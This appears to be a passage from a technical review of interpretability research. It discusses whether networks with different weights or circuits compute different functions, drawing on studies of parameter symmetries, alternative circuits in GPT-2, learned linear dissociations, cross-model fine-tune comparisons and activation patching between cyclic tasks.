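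Requiring small weights rules out the sheared network, whose squared weights add up to 12, but it can't choose between the separate and rotated ones. This holds in general. If the best product *W*₂*W*₁ has the singular value decomposition *USV*ᵀ, the smallest weights that produce it are

*W*₁ = *R*√*S* *V*ᵀ and *W*₂ = *U*√*S* *R*ᵀ

where *R* can be any matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. The input directions of the first layer and the output directions of the last are therefore comparable between two such networks, as are their strengths. The individual hidden units are not, and neither is the answer to whether each unit serves one subtask.

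### What a nonlinear function leaves free

A nonlinear function such as ReLU rules out most choices of *M* because it acts on each unit separately. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogued the freedom that remains in networks with one hidden layer. They proved that the known function-preserving changes affect the hidden features in only three ways:

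- **Adding a feature.** A new unit can have an outgoing weight of zero, or two identical new units can have outgoing weights that cancel.
- **Duplicating a feature.** Two copies of a unit can each have half its outgoing weight.
- **Rescaling a feature.** A unit's incoming weights can grow while its outgoing weights shrink.

One-to-one matching fails when features have been added or duplicated, because some units no longer have a single counterpart. Some correspondence is still guaranteed in ReLU networks, though not in linear ones. Each ReLU unit switches on at a boundary in input space, where it can bend the network's function. If the function bends at a boundary, every equivalent network in the catalogue has at least one unit that switches there, with incoming weights along the same line.

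The similarities between hidden activations are still very flexible in wide networks. Suppose we test a network on 100 images, none of which is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). Then 4,949 extra hidden units are enough to make its similarities correlate almost perfectly with any chosen pattern, or with its opposite, without changing the network's function.

Theiss and colleagues illustrated this with XOR, a task whose answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two simple solutions are

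ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − 2 ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

Both are right on all four possible inputs, but at (½, ½) the first returns 0 and the second returns 1. Networks can therefore have different weights because they learned different functions that agree on the training data. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit networks on XOR and found six solutions. These fell into two families that computed different functions, and the hidden-layer similarities of the two families were nearly uncorrelated. By adding units, they could make two networks with the same function look unrelated and two with different functions look alike.

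Minimising the sum of squared weights and biases again removes much of this freedom. Under certain conditions, which all six XOR solutions meet, it removes unnecessary features and makes each remaining one count in proportion to its contribution to the function, so the similarities are unique however wide the network is. Theiss and colleagues do not claim that their catalogue covers every way to preserve a function, and deeper networks have more freedom between layers.

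Ordinary networks also seem to benefit from avoiding unnecessary features. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, then rescaled units, duplicated them or added idle ones without changing the function. When they added noise to the weights, accuracy fell faster in all three altered versions than in the originals, although duplicates partly averaged out the noise. Training that favours small weights may be one reason why separate networks often develop similar activations. But it may still be possible to change a trained network's weights without changing its function, so comparisons of weights need to allow for this.

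### Several circuits in one network

Even with fixed weights, there may be more than one way to pick out a circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that identify which of two named people receives a gift. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

This gave two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each solved the task perfectly with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%, compared with about 1.9% for random circuits of the same sizes. If the circuits had come from two different tasks, such a low overlap would have looked like good evidence that the tasks were separate.

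Chen and colleagues forced the circuits to differ, so their result shows how low the overlap can be, and typical searches may find more overlap. The test also runs each circuit on its own, so it remains unclear whether GPT-2 normally relies on both.

Searches can also find different circuits without penalizing overlap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They searched separately with common and rare tokens, and extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, which suggests that the models copy rare and common tokens differently.

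Testing each circuit on all the tokens gave no reliable evidence that different weights mean separate functions. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of token also gave different circuits, so part of the apparent specialisation was noise from the search.

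Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected this difference. This makes the negative result on copying more convincing, although the tests would miss specialisation inside a component.

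The number of alternative neuron groups for a behaviour may depend on the example. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that language models often have such alternatives when their confidence in the answer is low, and less often when it is high.

### Separation in directions that mix units

The subtasks in the rotated network are separate in one sense, even though each unit serves both. Changing *a* moves the hidden activations along (0.8, −0.6), and changing *b* moves them along (0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so removing the first erases *a* and leaves *b* intact. In the sheared network, the two directions are (1, 0) and (2, 1), which are only 27 degrees apart. No rotation can put them on separate axes, but a more general linear transformation can.

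Saha and colleagues looked for this kind of separation in their networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. Of the two unrelated tasks they mainly compared, one is to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other is to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a matrix *Q* that turns the network's 256 hidden activations *h* into new coordinates *z* = *Qh*.
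2. Reserve one block of coordinates for each task and leave the rest as a remainder. Train *Q* so that each block alone contains enough information for its task.
3. Run the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and convert the coordinates back with *Q*⁻¹.
4. Measure how far accuracy falls on both tasks, then repeat with the other block.

The dissociation score is

score = smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop

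or zero if this is negative. For example, suppose removing the first block lowers accuracy by 50 points on the first task and 5 on the second, while removing the second block lowers it by 10 and 40. The intended drops are 50 and 40 and the unintended ones are 5 and 10, so the score is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

The result depended on the networks' nonlinear function. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

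| What the blocks may consist of | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any independent directions, with limited stretching | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more careful search for the best units raised the tanh networks' score only to 0.08, so choosing the wrong units doesn't explain the earlier score of zero. The two tasks seem to use mixed directions.

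A mask over individual weights would miss such a separation. Removing a unit-length direction *u* from the activations has the same effect as replacing every matrix *W* that takes them as input with *W*(*I* − *uu*ᵀ). If *u* involves all the units, this slightly changes nearly every weight in *W*, but a mask can only keep or delete each weight.

### Can a freer choice manufacture separation?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, for any network and any algorithm, some nonlinear transformation aligns the two. In its experiments, the alignment was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. A separation between functions found with an unrestricted transformation would therefore reveal little about the network.

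Linear transformations are much more limited, and Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check that the transformations weren't creating the separation. One control applied the same search to pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The highest score for any of these pairs was 0.052, so the search doesn't separate every pair of tasks it is given.

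Other controls used ten networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Learned linear transformations scored 0.261 on average, compared with 0.0009 for random transformations with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for transformations trained on shuffled answers. Units and perpendicular directions both scored near zero, so all the evidence for separation in these networks comes from the learned linear transformations, the most flexible method.

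The search procedure favours flexible transformations, so some of the rise in scores from units to mixed directions is built in. During training, Saha and colleagues kept the version of *Q* with the best estimate of separation, and they started the more flexible searches from the results of the less flexible ones. However, they measured the final scores on new trials, and a rise from 0.00 to 0.37 would be hard to explain this way. The 0.37 is also easier to interpret than the 0.47, because a rotation can't stretch a weak difference into a strong one.

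### Comparing fine-tunes of different models

Models with different architectures have weight matrices of different sizes, so their updates can't be compared entry by entry. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) compared the effects of the updates instead. They fine-tuned six models that match images with text, including CLIP and SigLIP, on the eight image tasks Xia used.

Each model assigns a cosine similarity to every pair of an image and a text prompt, such as a photo and "a satellite image of a forest". Park and Cho describe a fine-tune by how it changes these similarities:

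*D*ᵢⱼ = similarity of image *i* and prompt *j* after fine-tuning − similarity before

The table *D* has one row per image and one column per prompt, whatever the model's architecture, so one can compare two fine-tunes by taking the cosine between their tables.

The average cosine similarity was 0.473 for different models fine-tuned on the same task and 0.227 for the same model fine-tuned on different tasks. On average, then, the task matters more than the model, which comparing the raw weights could not have shown.

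There are exceptions. EuroSAT and RESISC45, which both contain images taken from above, had a cosine of 0.573 within one model. Cars and SUN397 had a cosine of −0.149. EuroSAT and RESISC45 were also among the closest pairs in Xia's comparison of weight updates.

Some agreement between models is inevitable because any successful fine-tune has to bring images closer to the prompts for their correct classes, however it does so. The 0.473 is therefore evidence of similar function but doesn't show that the models have similar circuits. It also leaves a lot unexplained, since Park and Cho estimate that the part specific to each model is about as large as the part the models share.

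Their transfer experiments show more directly that the same function can have different weights. They took the tables for two tasks from two models and edited a third model to reproduce both sets of changes. The original fine-tunes had changed attention matrices throughout the image encoder, but this edit changed only the third model's last layer. It raised accuracy on the two tasks by 18.1 and 11.6 points, or 80% and 74% of the gain from tables measured on the third model itself. Random tables of the same size sharply reduced accuracy.

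Similar tables didn't guarantee good transfer. When Park and Cho compared models on each task's own images and prompts, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 for Cars and 0.79 for EuroSAT. But using another model's table lost 61% of the possible gain on Cars and only 11% on EuroSAT.

### Exchanging operations between cyclic tasks

Counting two days on from Wednesday requires the same operation as counting two months on from March, but on a different cycle. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tested whether a language model's circuit for one such task could supply the operation for another. In each problem, the model had to find the item one or two steps forwards or backwards in a cycle, such as weekdays, months, musical notes or clock positions.

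A search of one layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct found, for seven of nine tasks, a small set of feed-forward neurons that was enough to preserve most of the model's preference for the right answer. The median overlap between two tasks' sets, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was 0.122, so the circuits seemed mostly separate.

They then moved activations between tasks. To test whether the month circuit could help with weekdays, they ran a weekday problem and set the month circuit's neurons to zero. Next, they filled those neurons with their activations from a month problem at the corresponding point in its cycle. If *M* is the model's preference for the right weekday over the best wrong one, the restoration score is

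(*M* patched − *M* ablated) / (*M* full − *M* ablated)

A score of 1 means the month activations repaired all the damage. Across 42 ordered pairs of tasks, activations from a problem with the same shift restored 0.651 more than those from a problem with a different shift (95% interval 0.474 to 0.838). For example, activations from moving one month forwards helped with moving one day forwards more than activations from moving two months backwards did. The activations must therefore carry information about the shift in a form that other tasks can use.

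This is weaker evidence that separate circuits can replace each other. The experiment removed the source task's neurons and counted a comparison only if this affected the target task, so the target task must have relied on some of those neurons, whether or not the search had included them in the target task's circuit. Only three of the seven circuits still met the original standard on new prompts, so the low overlap may partly reflect incomplete circuits. Feucht and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that Llama-3.1-8B uses one set of 28 neurons for addition in several cyclic tasks, which would fit this explanation.

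The other two controls make the result less clear. One used activations from the opposite side of the source cycle, and the other used random neurons in place of the circuit. Matching activations restored only 0.252 more than the average of all three controls. Since they restored 0.651 more than the wrong-shift control, their average advantage over the other two must have been about 0.05. Information about the shift may be spread widely through the layer instead of being confined to the selected neurons.

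Desai and Pendharkar also tried to predict which pairs would transfer best by measuring how similarly two circuits moved activations around a circle. This similarity had almost no correlation with transfer (0.031). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only ten usable comparisons, too few to check the main result on a second model. A stricter test would be to remove the target task's own circuit as well, then check whether activations from the source circuit could still restore the right answer.
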